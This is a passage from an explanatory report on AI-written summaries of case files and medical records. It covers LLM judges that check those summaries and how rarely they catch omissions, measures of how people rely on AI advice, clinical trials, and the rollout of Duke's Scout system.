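| 6 | Reads the two-page claim form and writes down five questions that will decide the case, with provisional answers | Writes a linked summary with no recommendation, and lists every document with its dates and any pages it couldn't read |
| 3 | Reads the summary and the list of documents | Answers the five questions from the file, without seeing the caseworker's answers |
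| 8 | Searches the whole file for each question and reads the passages found | Returns the passages in their original words |
| 3 | Opens the links for the six claims that matter most | Shows each passage beside the claim |
| 5 | Reads three pages, picked at random, that the summary doesn't cite | Picks the pages |
| 5 | Resolves any disagreements, then writes a decision that cites pages of the file | Shows where its answers differ from the caseworker's |

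One question might be how far the claimant can walk without stopping. The summary repeats the 20 metres given on the claim form, but leaves out a physiotherapist's note on page 37 that gives 200 metres on a good day. The caseworker finds the note by searching. Neither figure settles the claim, but the caseworker now knows to ask how often the claimant has good days. Writing the questions first gives a person some control over what counts as relevant, much as approving the themes does for officials using the UK government's Consult tool.

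The system receives the questions but not the provisional answers, because it might otherwise agree with them, as GPT-4 agreed with the doctors. The caseworker sees the system's answers last, after reading the evidence. The questions should also be neutral. For example, "How far can the claimant walk?" is a better search query than "evidence that the claimant can't walk".

Reading random pages is a weak safeguard for any single claim. If the summary leaves 30 pages uncited and one of them contains a decisive fact, a caseworker who reads three has a 10% chance of finding it. The random pages are more useful to the employer, because if 100 out of 1,000 files have such a page, caseworkers should find about ten of them, enough to estimate roughly how often the summaries omit something important. An automated checker could read all the uncited pages, but it would have its own blind spots.

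This workflow combines parts that researchers have tested separately, mostly on other tasks, so an employer should try it on files with known answers before relying on it. The workflow also needs a rule for when half an hour is not enough. The caseworker should read the whole file if the system couldn't read a page, if two records conflict on a deciding question, or if the search finds a decisive fact that the summary omitted. If one file in five needs a full reading, the average time per file is 46 minutes, which is 34 minutes less than reading every file in full. If more than five files in eight need one, reading every file in full from the start would be quicker.

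## Can a second AI check the summary first?

The usual automated check on a summary is an LLM judge, which can compare the summary with the source record in seconds before a person reads it. Judges are good at finding claims that the record does not support, but much worse at detecting omissions. In a benchmark from August 2026, the best method identified 37% of the notes that had an omission.

### Checking each claim

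*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks summaries of hospital stays against the patient's notes. A language model splits the summary into separate claims and the notes into separate facts. For each claim, a search engine retrieves up to 50 relevant facts, and the model labels the claim as supported, not supported or not addressed by those facts.

VeriFact found support for 27 of the 30 claims in one AI summary. The summary said that doctors had intubated a 77-year-old man because of worsening septic shock, but VeriFact marked this claim as unsupported because the nursing notes recorded that they had intubated him for a procedure. Splitting text into separate claims can also introduce mistakes. The model took a sentence listing several tests and several negative results and produced the claim that a heart ultrasound had shown no infection around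 the eye.

To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements about 100 patients. On AI-written summaries, VeriFact matched the clinicians' consensus on up to 92.7% of sentences, while individual clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7%. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is better than the average clinician, but the comparison favours VeriFact because a consensus contains fewer mistakes than one person's judgement. Most of the statements were also true, so even a checker that approved every statement would have scored well. When at least one clinician called a sentence unsupported, the clinicians agreed only 31% of the time.

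VeriFact does not look for omissions. A summary that left out the dye reaction could still get a perfect score.

### 500 pairs of notes

Fox and colleagues, who also ran the scribe study, built the August benchmark to measure whether judges notice omissions. They needed notes with a known gap, but they could not use clinicians' existing notes as the answer key because all 98 that they audited differed materially from the transcript. So they had one AI model list the facts in each transcript, had other models audit the list, and corrected the note to match. They then made flawed copies with one error each. Of these, 298 lacked a fact and 202 had something added or altered. Removing a fact was hard because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place.

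The test used eight simple judges, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with its reasoning turned off. Some prompts asked only whether the transcript supported the note, and others also asked whether anything important was missing. Each judge gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score, and did so either once or eight times.

The main measure was how often a judge rated the flawed note below the sound version of the same note. Ties counted as half, so guessing would score 0.5. The eight judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact.

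A hospital would have only one version of each note to check. When notes were judged this way, the best of the eight flagged 8.3% of notes that had an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Two others flagged over 40% of notes that had an omission, but also about 32% of complete ones.

Results also depend on the model. With one of the same prompts, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 19.9% of notes that had an omission and 2.1% of complete notes. It still scored much higher on added or altered content (0.96) than on missing facts (0.68), though newer models may narrow the gap.

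Doctors may not share this weakness. In the Biro study, they caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

### Why a missing fact is hard to detect

A judge, like a reader following source links, has nothing to check when a fact is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with a simpler task, giving models a complete poem and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asking which lines were missing. The score combined the share of missing lines a model found with the share of its answers that were correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.5%, Llama 4 Maverick 32.8% and GPT-4.1 mini 30.2%. When the models instead had to find inserted lines from *Harry Potter*, all three scored about 99.5%.

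Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate each piece of text to the others, because a gap contains no text for it to pick out. Consistent with this, scores rose by 35.7% on average when the researchers marked each missing line. The models they tested are now old, and markers would not help a judge because anyone who knew where to put them would already have found the omissions.

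Telling an AI judge to look for omissions helps a little. When Fox and colleagues added that instruction to a judge already in commercial use, it flagged 26% of the notes that had an omission, up from 13%. It also flagged 12% of complete notes, both with and without the instruction.

### Replacing one question with a checklist

They got better results by replacing the open question "Is anything missing?" with a specific question about each fact. Suppose that a patient mentions an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, and the note leaves it out. The check then has five steps:

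1. One model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the medically important facts with evidence for each. The allergy is one of about 39.
2. A second model removes unsupported and duplicate facts, then grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. It grades the allergy as critical.
3. A third model looks for each fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent. It does not see the grades, which could affect how hard it looks.
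4. The second model looks again for the facts marked absent. It can overturn a verdict only by quoting the passage where the fact appears.
5. Ordinary software flags the note if a critical fact is still absent.

The last step matters because an average would hide omissions. Complete notes scored about 95% for coverage of the listed facts, and notes with an omission scored 93%. At the same false alarm rate, flagging any missing critical fact found 2.7 times as many omissions as flagging notes whose average fell below a cut-off.

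The second version does the whole job with one prompt. A program that repeatedly rewrites and tests prompts had produced the same method of listing the facts and then checking them. The prompt worked well only after the researchers turned on the model's reasoning, which gave it room to list and check the facts. The model scores each note out of 10, and any score below 10 counts as a flag. The results below use the majority verdict from three runs.

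| | Five-step version | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged notes with an omission | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Flagged notes with a critical omission | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Wrongly flagged complete notes | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Reported cost per note | $0.45 | $0.05 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact | A low score |

When a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared under another heading, the five-step version caught none of the 57 cases and the single prompt caught four. A doctor who looked only under "allergies" could also miss an allergy listed elsewhere. The five-step version is also poor at detecting fabrications, so it needs an ordinary judge alongside it.

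The researchers work at Composo, which sells AI evaluation tools, and they designed the five-step version themselves. They also built the benchmark by listing facts from transcripts, which could favour a judge that works the same way. However, a cruder checklist with different prompts ranked the paired notes about as well, and the researchers have published the benchmark and prompts for others to test.

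### What a flag would mean

Suppose a clinic produces 100 notes and 15 have an omission, about the rate in the scribe study. The single prompt would flag five or six of those 15, and wrongly flag about five of the other 85. About half the flags would be correct. Nine or ten of the 89 unflagged notes would still have an omission, so a clean result would lower the chance of an omission only from 15% to about 11%.

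Those rates come from notes with one planted error. When Fox and colleagues tried the same rule on 261 notes from commercial scribes, the single prompt flagged 85.1% of notes with a verified omission, but also 44.2% of notes in which the scribe study had found nothing wrong. In the clinic, it would flag about 13 of the 15 notes with an omission and 38 of the other 85. Some of those 38 might contain omissions that the scribe study had missed, but a doctor would still have to reread about half the notes.

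After the researchers reset the cut-off using the real notes, the single prompt found 32.2% of omissions with 5.2% false alarms. A hospital would therefore need a set of its own notes with known errors to choose a sensible cut-off. The five-step version flagged 51.7% of the real notes with an omission and 22.4% of those without a known error. In 34 of the 45 notes it correctly flagged, it named the missing fact identified in the scribe study.

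### Finding omissions in long records

A checklist is harder to make for a hospital chart than for one consultation, because the chart contains far more facts and it is less clear which of them matter. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to score every sentence in the source for importance and for whether the summary covers it, then highlights sentences that seem important and missing. It sets its cut-offs using documents with known errors, so that on average it misses no more than a chosen share of omissions.

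With that share set at 15%, CARE caught 89% to 92% of omissions across five types of document. But it had to highlight 29% of the sentences in consultation transcripts and 62% to 66% of those in long hospital records. A doctor who had to read nearly two-thirds of the record would save little time.

In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) used clinicians' past decisions to judge which information matters. They trained a small model on 5,000 hospital admissions with clinician-written summaries to predict which sentences in the notes a clinician would include. For a new AI summary, OmitEHR picks the 100 sentences from the patient's notes that are most likely to matter, and a language model checks whether the summary covers them. This takes under 20 seconds and costs $0.03 to $0.13, however long the record is.

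Two clinicians reviewed OmitEHR's top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician confirmed 56.4% of the 250 suggestions as meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 28.4%. When a language model judged importance instead, the figures were 33.2% and 6.8%. The review included no sentences that the summaries already covered, so it cannot show how readily the clinicians would have agreed with a false alarm. The researchers did not measure how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because that would have required reading every record in full.

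OmitEHR would not have found the dye reaction, because it reads only notes from the current hospital stay. Even if it had read the 2020 note, it might have ranked the reaction low if doctors seldom mention such reactions in their summaries.

### Errors that the writer and checker share

A second AI is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the first AI leaves out an important fact in 10% of summaries and the second misses half of all omissions. If their mistakes are unrelated, 5% of summaries still lack an important fact after the check. But if both rely on a search that covers only the last two years, they will both miss every older fact.

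Using the same model to write and check a summary could have a similar effect. In the VeriFact study, Llama 3.1 wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged the claims. The researchers gave it different instructions for each job but did not test whether another model would have caught more errors.

CARE offers some indirect evidence. Its judge was GPT-5 mini, and another OpenAI model, GPT-5, labelled the errors used to set the cut-offs. Bedi and colleagues tested what would happen if the labels contained the same mistakes the judge made. For one hospital's discharge summaries, the share with a fabrication that CARE missed rose to 27%, above the 15% target.

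The researchers also tried CARE on consultation summaries written by different models. To meet the same target, it had to flag 14% of the sentences written by Llama 3.3, 38% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 48% of those by GPT-5 mini and 62% of those by GPT-5. The researchers suspect that the newer models wrote more sentences that the judge rated as only partly supported. Another possible explanation is that the judge may be poor at separating good sentences from bad ones when they come from models in its own family.

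A hospital can make the summariser and the checker less likely to share errors by choosing a checker from a different developer and letting it run its own search of the patient's record. VeriFact agreed with clinicians more often when it searched the entire record instead of just the current stay. These measures don't help if the record is wrong.

### Does a clean report make the reviewer less careful?

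None of these studies tested whether people check less carefully after an AI finds nothing wrong. It could matter a great deal. In the clinic example, suppose that the doctor corrects every omission the single prompt flags, and that her own review catches either a third or half of the others:

| Omissions left in 100 notes | Doctor catches a third | Doctor catches half |
|---|---|---|
| No AI checker | 10.0 | 7.5 |
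| AI checker, and the doctor reviews every note | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| AI checker, and the doctor reviews only flagged notes | 9.5 | 9.5 |

If the doctor stops reviewing unflagged notes, the checker hardly helps in the first case and makes things worse in the second.

The closest test is a small trial of CARE, in which three clinicians who co-wrote the paper completed 75 reviews. They found 50.4% of omissions without CARE and 60.3% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviews took about 11 minutes either way. The paper's headline figure of 79.0% with CARE also includes omissions that CARE highlighted but the clinician did not mark. In an automated check of the edited summaries, editing had reduced omissions by about the same amount with and without CARE.

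There was no sign in the trial that highlighting made the clinicians search less, but they knew they were looking for omissions and had no other work to do. A busy doctor might take "no problems found" as a reason to stop checking. A more accurate report from a judge like VeriFact would be "20 claims checked and supported; missing information not checked".

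## How can we tell whether human judgement has improved?

A tool can fix omissions in a summary without improving the decision someone makes from it. An employer could measure at least seven things to find out whether its staff judge cases better, and these don't always improve together.

| What to measure | How | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes per case | Checks that people skipped to save time |
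| Effort | Ratings of mental demand | Whether people thought enough about the case |
| Satisfaction | Ratings of trust or usefulness | Errors that users never noticed |
| Written product | Blind ratings of the note or report | A wrong decision behind a well-written note |
| Decision | Share of cases decided correctly | How much harm each mistake does |
| Outcome | What later happens to the patient or claimant | Effects too slow or small for the study to detect |
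| Later skill | Accuracy without the AI, months later | Whether staff will ever have to work without it |

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria, shows that different measures of improvement can give very different results. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after reading a language model's feedback. They changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and reported high satisfaction with the advice. Academic physicians who later reviewed some of the notes saw signs of improvement. But doctors at the clinics, who examined the same patients and rated the plans blind, found no significant improvement on average. The health workers also did not get significantly better at detecting conditions that laboratory tests could confirm.

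Better decisions may not lead to better outcomes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial in which AI support raised the number of breast cancers found at screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Cancers that surfaced between screenings occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers did not measure deaths. A Kenyan trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, found no significant difference in treatment failures.

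### Accuracy and reliance

Two formulas compare how often people decide correctly with and without AI:

augmentation = accuracy with AI − accuracy of the person alone

complementarity = accuracy with AI − accuracy of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher

Suppose a caseworker alone decides 70% of cases correctly, the AI alone 80%, and the two together 76%. Augmentation is +6 percentage points because the caseworker does better with the AI than without it, and complementarity is −4 because the two together do worse than the AI alone.

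Two more formulas measure reliance. They use only the cases in which the person's first answer and the AI's advice disagree and one of them is right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) and *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) both give versions of them:

acceptance of right advice = times the person switched to right advice ÷ times right advice contradicted a wrong first answer

resistance to wrong advice = times the person kept a right answer ÷ times wrong advice contradicted a right first answer

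Suppose that the caseworker decides 100 cases, and that the AI gives either a bare conclusion or a conclusion with persuasive written reasons:

| First answers | Cases | Right in the end, bare advice | Right in the end, advice with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker and AI both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Only the caseworker right | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
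| Total | 100 | 76 | 80 |

With the written reasons, accuracy rises from 76% to 80%, and acceptance of right advice rises from 40% to 80%. But resistance to wrong advice falls from 80% to 40%, so the AI's advice now leads the caseworker to get six decisions wrong that they would have got right alone, up from two. An employer that looked only at accuracy would choose the written reasons, although a caseworker who accepted all the advice without reading it would also score 80%.

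Giving reasons rescues eight more decisions and spoils four more, so it does net harm if the harm from one spoiled decision outweighs the benefit of two rescued ones. Low resistance also becomes dangerous if the AI gets worse, perhaps because the office starts to handle an unfamiliar kind of claim. Suppose that, in 100 cases, the AI and the caseworker are both right in 40, only the AI is right in 15, and only the caseworker is right in 30. At the same rates of acceptance and resistance, accuracy would be 64% with reasons and 70% with bare advice, which is no better than the caseworker would do alone.

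Ratings of trust cannot reveal this problem. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance objectively, and they point out that people may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them. Twenty of the studies used novices, so it is unclear how well the results apply to professionals.

### People with AI against either alone

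The usual baseline for this research is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Part of that shortfall may be an artefact, because luck helps to determine which of two measured scores is higher, so using the higher one as the comparison slightly inflates the score to beat.

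The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Adding AI produced complementarity when people were better alone (g = 0.46), but the combination did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone (g = −0.54). One team in the analysis used the same procedure for several tasks. Participants were better than the AI at classifying birds, and improved further with its help. They were worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews, and on that task the combination did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

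Human-AI combinations also did worse on decisions (g = −0.27) than on creative tasks such as writing (g = 0.19, which could be due to chance). Neither average describes a synthesis system well, because the AI writes a text and a person then uses it to make a decision.

The pattern has persisted with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). However, only 171 results included a score for the AI alone, so most of this research cannot show whether people with AI did better than both. Studies that gave people and AI different parts of a task tended to have better results on both comparisons. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage,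 so some of the data may be wrong.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) explains mathematically why a better AI makes complementarity harder to achieve. If the AI is more accurate than the person, and the person never abandons an answer they both gave, complementarity equals the share of cases in which the person rightly overrules the AI minus the share in which the person wrongly does. With bare advice, the caseworker in the example overruled the AI rightly 8 times and wrongly 12 times, which gives −4 points.

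The researchers applied their method to seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis, and decided again. Clinicians and AI together were more accurate than either alone in three studies, and in all three the clinicians had been more accurate than the AI. The largest gain was among orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays, who scored 79% alone and 88% with an AI that scored 78%.

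In the other four studies, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the combination did worse than the AI alone. Judging by Campagner and colleagues' counts, this was mainly because the clinicians ignored the AI when it was right. They accepted right advice only 16% to 41% of the time, but resisted wrong advice 85% to 91% of the time. The researchers instead suggest a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The AI was simulated in all four studies, and committing to a first answer may have made the clinicians reluctant to change it.

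### Trials with doctors

The 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues found almost no benefit from giving physicians GPT-4, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful gain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores ran from −4 to 8 points. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, but this came from only three runs through six cases. Physicians with GPT-4 spent slightly less time on each case, but that difference could be due to chance.

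Most later trials have found clear gains. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* tested 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands, and those with access to GPT-4o did significantly better on written cases. In the trial of 70 clinicians by Everett and colleagues, doctors also did better with AI than with ordinary resources.

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 doctors difficult kidney cases and asked for up to three diagnoses. Doctors working without AI listed the right diagnosis in 37.2% of cases, while those shown suggestions from GPT-5 listed it in 57.5%. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%. Before seeing the suggestions, the doctors in the AI group had been right in only 25.4% of cases, so they improved by 32 points on their own first answers but finished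 only 20 points ahead of the group without AI. They may have tried less hard at first because they knew help was coming, or the group may have been weaker by chance.

When GPT-5 was right and a doctor's first answer was wrong, the doctor switched to the right answer in 85 of 178 cases (48%). Bentegeac and colleagues also report that wrong advice led doctors to abandon only 1 of 69 right first answers. But 69 appears to be the total number of right first answers, including those that GPT-5 agreed with, so doctors could have resisted wrong advice much less often than the figure suggests.

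*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that listens to a consultation and suggests diagnoses and questions. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The right diagnosis was among their top three in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it. Their first choice was right in 47.8% without it and 57.0% with it, but this difference could be due to chance. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer, and the doctors rated their satisfaction 4.46 out of 5.

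The trial also measured over-reliance without requiring doctors to give an answer before they saw the AI's, so its method would suit summaries. The assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but doctors could see them in only about half. When the suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for doctors who could not. Many of the mistakes that look like over-reliance would therefore probably have happened anyway. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8), which suggests over-reliance but does not establish it.

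The assistant seemed to help most with the hardest quarter of cases (a gain of 44 points) and to do harm with the easiest (a loss of 8). This contrast is probably exaggerated, because Cusacovich and colleagues ranked difficulty by how well doctors in the same trial did without help. A case where those doctors did badly by chance would be ranked as hard and would also make the assistant's benefit look larger. GPT-4o both played the patients and powered the assistant, which may have made the patients' answers unusually easy for the assistant to interpret. At least one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

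Experience may affect who benefits from AI help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 Chinese physicians each diagnosed five rare blood diseases from real admission records. They answered first alone, then after seeing ten possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and again after reading its reasoning. The list significantly improved the answers of recently qualified doctors and of specialists in other fields, but blood specialists, who started with higher scores, did not improve significantly. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, by contrast, senior physicians gained nearly as much as less experienced ones. Their accuracy rose from 59% to 83%, though part of that gain may have come from seeing the cases a second time.

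When the model's list of blood diseases left out the right one, physicians' answers usually stayed the same or got worse, and reading the model's reasoning did not help. Yu and colleagues conclude that wrong output can mislead doctors. However, their main analysis grouped unchanged answers with worse ones, so a physician who sensibly ignored a bad list would have counted the same as one who was misled by it.

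### Should the person step back?

In some of these studies, the AI would have done better if nobody had been able to overrule it:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |
| Reading spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | +9 | +9 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
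| Diagnosing general cases (2024) | 74% | 92% | 76% | +2 | −16 |
| Diagnosing kidney cases (2026) | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% | +20.3 | −19.6 |

If only accuracy matters and the AI is most accurate on its own, giving a person the final say makes the results worse on average. In the kidney trial, using GPT-5's answers in place of the doctors' would have raised accuracy by nearly 20 points. Agarwal and colleagues also predict that fact-checking accuracy would fall if people made every final decision with a strong model's help.

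A person may know something the AI does not. The psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. A doctor who has examined a patient may know several such facts, but in most of the trials the AI and the doctor get the same written case, which removes that advantage. *ComplLLM* (2026) cites research on algorithms that use people's extra knowledge of a case.

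When an AI is more accurate than a doctor, what she knows that the AI does not will improve decisions only if she overrules it correctly more often than incorrectly. This did not happen in four of the seven clinical studies. She could also add what she knows to the record and let the AI decide. Her knowledge is therefore a strong reason to involve her, but a weaker reason to give her the final decision.

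*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues that an AI trained on populations cannot provide certainty about an individual patient. A doctor also learns from other patients and cannot provide certainty either, so the argument favours her only if she knows something relevant about this patient that the AI has missed.

A stronger reply is that the right choice can depend on values as well as predictions. An operation might give a frail patient another year of life but keep them in hospital for several weeks. An AI might estimate the odds of these outcomes better than any doctor, but the right choice would still depend on what the patient wants. This is a good reason for the patient and doctor to make the choice, but it does not justify replacing an accurate estimate with a worse one.

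People also want someone to answer for a decision. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that responsibility for an unassisted decision lies with an identifiable, licensed clinician, while AI spreads it among developers, hospitals and users. Removing the doctor could leave a patient with no obvious person to question. But a doctor who signs a decision without being able to check it offers the patient little protection. A hospital could also accept responsibility itself.

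Scores for AI alone are also hard to apply to synthesis systems. Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify diagnosis without a doctor, partly because clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts in each case. The model started from a good human summary, so its 92% score is weak evidence of how it would do with a 95,000-word chart.

The case for leaving a judgement to AI is strongest when the question is narrow, the AI has all the relevant information, and researchers can check its answers, as in diabetic eye screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which an AI working without a specialist correctly identified 87.2% of those with the eye disease and 90.7% of those without it. Decisions about disability claims or treatment plans rarely meet all three conditions.

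### Skill without the AI

Even partial automation could make the people who remain worse at their work. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues that if AI handles the routine cases, doctors will be left with the hardest ones and lose the practice that keeps them skilled.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. A 2025 study of Polish endoscopy centres, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, compared examinations done without AI before and after the centres started using it routinely. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

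The doctors may have lost skill, or they may have become less attentive because they were used to the AI pointing things out. The study also compared different patients at different times, with no group of doctors who never used AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. A stronger study would calculate:

effect on later skill = change in unassisted accuracy among AI users − change among similar people who did not use AI

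Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in a randomised experiment that gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students maths practice with or without GPT-4. Students who used an ordinary chatbot got 48% higher grades in practice, but then scored 17% lower on an exam without AI than students who had practised without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. These results may not apply to doctors who read AI summaries, because the students were learning something new, while most of those doctors already know how to read a chart.

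AI syntheses may also leave people with a shallower understanding of what they read. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) asked people to learn about everyday topics, such as planting a vegetable garden, from either an AI synthesis or ordinary web links, and then write advice for someone else. Across seven studies with more than 10,000 participants, those who used the synthesis tended to feel they had learned less, and their advice was sparser and less original. This happened even when both groups received the same core facts.

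Those participants were mostly beginners writing general advice, and the researchers did not test what they remembered months later. A doctor needs to understand one patient well enough to make a decision, and a good summary might help with that more than a rushed search through the chart. Researchers could test this by taking the summary away after the decision and asking the doctor about facts that would matter if the patient's condition changed. To track skill over time, a hospital could have each doctor work a few cases a month from the chart alone, which would also keep them in practice.

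## What happened when hospitals used AI summaries?

Hospitals that have tried AI summaries report that work on charts takes less effort and, in some cases, less time. Their studies did not measure whether doctors made better decisions. Two studies at Kenyan clinics did measure this, but they tested an assistant that checks clinicians' notes, not one that summarises charts. Clinicians who used it recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans, but neither study showed that more of their patients recovered.

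### How Scout gathers its evidence

When a Duke doctor gives Scout a task, a language model called the orchestrator plans the search. For a simple question, it calls one helper program, which fetches the patient's notes and picks out useful passages. For a harder one, it can call several helpers that each handle one kind of data, such as medications or lab results. If the doctor asks how a drug affected a patient's potassium level, Scout can look up when the drug was ordered and then fetch the test results from around that time.

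Each helper keeps the ID number of every note or result it uses, and the final answer includes these numbers. When the doctor clicks a citation, Scout opens an evidence card, a panel that shows the original result or the relevant passage of the note. In the heart failure pilot described earlier, doctors had to find the cited note themselves.

Duke removed the shortcut for searching a patient's whole history partly to save money, but Yeh and colleagues explain that doctors can still search it by entering the dates by hand. A doctor who thinks to look back that far could therefore find the 2020 note about the dye. Cost is also less of an obstacle now. The median cost of a task fell from $1.35 in February 2026 to $0.09 in September, although shorter searches probably account for part of the fall.

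### The trial behind the rollout

*A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026) tested the system with 20 staff and 200 cases. Senior physicians in seven specialties each wrote a realistic task and chose ten patients' charts for it. One task was to record the tumour's type and stage, past treatments and similar facts in a template for a tumour board, a meeting where specialists discuss a patient's cancer treatment. Each participant completed five cases with Scout and five with the ordinary record system, in a random order.

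A typical case took 9.7 minutes without Scout and 6.0 minutes with it, a saving of 37.6% (95% confidence interval 31.1% to 43.5%). The researchers told participants to verify Scout's output and to stop the clock only when they felt comfortable submitting the case for review. This makes the saving more credible than one that excludes checking time. However, participants timed themselves with a stopwatch, and the researchers did not report how much checking participants did. Doctors outside a trial may check less, which would save more time but let more errors through.

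The physician who wrote each task then scored the finished reports from 0 to 10, without knowing which ones Scout had helped produce. The researchers had decided in advance to call Scout "non-inferior" if the confidence interval ruled out a loss of more than half a point. Scout met this standard for accuracy (0.20 points higher, confidence interval −0.20 to 0.61) and relevance (0.05 higher, −0.33 to 0.43). Completeness was 0.84 points higher with Scout (0.44 to 1.24).

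Rare, serious errors barely change an average score. If Scout caused one report in 50 to lose five points, the average would fall by only a tenth of a point.

Having the evaluators write the tasks also had mixed effects. They had chosen charts they already knew, which made it easier for them to notice missing facts. But they had also decided which facts the templates asked for, so a report could look complete while omitting something important that no heading covered. The headings may also have helped Scout by indicating what to look for.

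Participants found the work less demanding with Scout but thought they had performed slightly worse, although the evaluators' scores did not support this. Gao and colleagues suggest that people may have been more confident in facts they had found themselves.

The researchers also checked all 187 claims in five of Scout's outputs by hand and found that six lacked support. Two of the six were true but had no proper citation. The other four either relied on outdated information that newer notes contradicted or misclassified symptoms. Yeh and colleagues later wrote that this check found "no fabricated content", which is accurate but leaves out the errors it did find. The check covered only claims that Scout had made, so it could not reveal omissions.

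### From 20 users to 2,635

Between September 2025 and early August 2026, 2,635 people gave Scout 80,465 tasks involving 37,002 patient records. Two-thirds of these users started in the four weeks after the general launch in July, which required a training course of about 11 minutes. Summarising was the most common task, at 40% of the total. Among users the researchers could follow for long enough, 60% used Scout in the month after they started and 46% in the sixth month.

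Staff evidently find Scout useful. In a survey of 100 early users, some reported saving 5 to 15 minutes per patient, and some said Scout had found information they had missed. But Yeh and colleagues did not reassess Scout's accuracy or measure patient outcomes. They also do not report how often users opened the evidence cards, which matters because in most experiments people seldom open source links.

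### A plausible wrong dose

Duke discovered two defects while expanding access. In the first, a helper could fail partway through a search, after it had begun returning evidence. Scout checked for evidence only once, when the helper's turn ended, so it could in principle write an answer without any evidence. Duke moved the check to just before Scout writes its answer and added two automatic tests that run before every software update.

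The second defect is more worrying for human review. In April 2026, clinicians were evaluating a task that drafts discharge summaries, which tell a patient's other doctors what happened in hospital. They found the model sometimes misread doses written in sentences and added them up wrongly. Yeh and colleagues give no example, but a model might read "10 mg, as two 5 mg tablets" and report a dose of 20 mg. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the mistake. A source link would lead to the right sentence, but a reader unfamiliar with those conventions could misread it the same way.

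Duke told the model to copy medication details word for word and never calculate a dose, first in the discharge task and eventually in Scout's standing instructions for every user. Yeh and colleagues say that no affected output entered a patient's chart. Their statement seems to cover only the task they evaluated, because hundreds of staff were already using Scout for other work. The researchers acknowledge that they have no complete record of incidents.

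### Approving a prompt in stages

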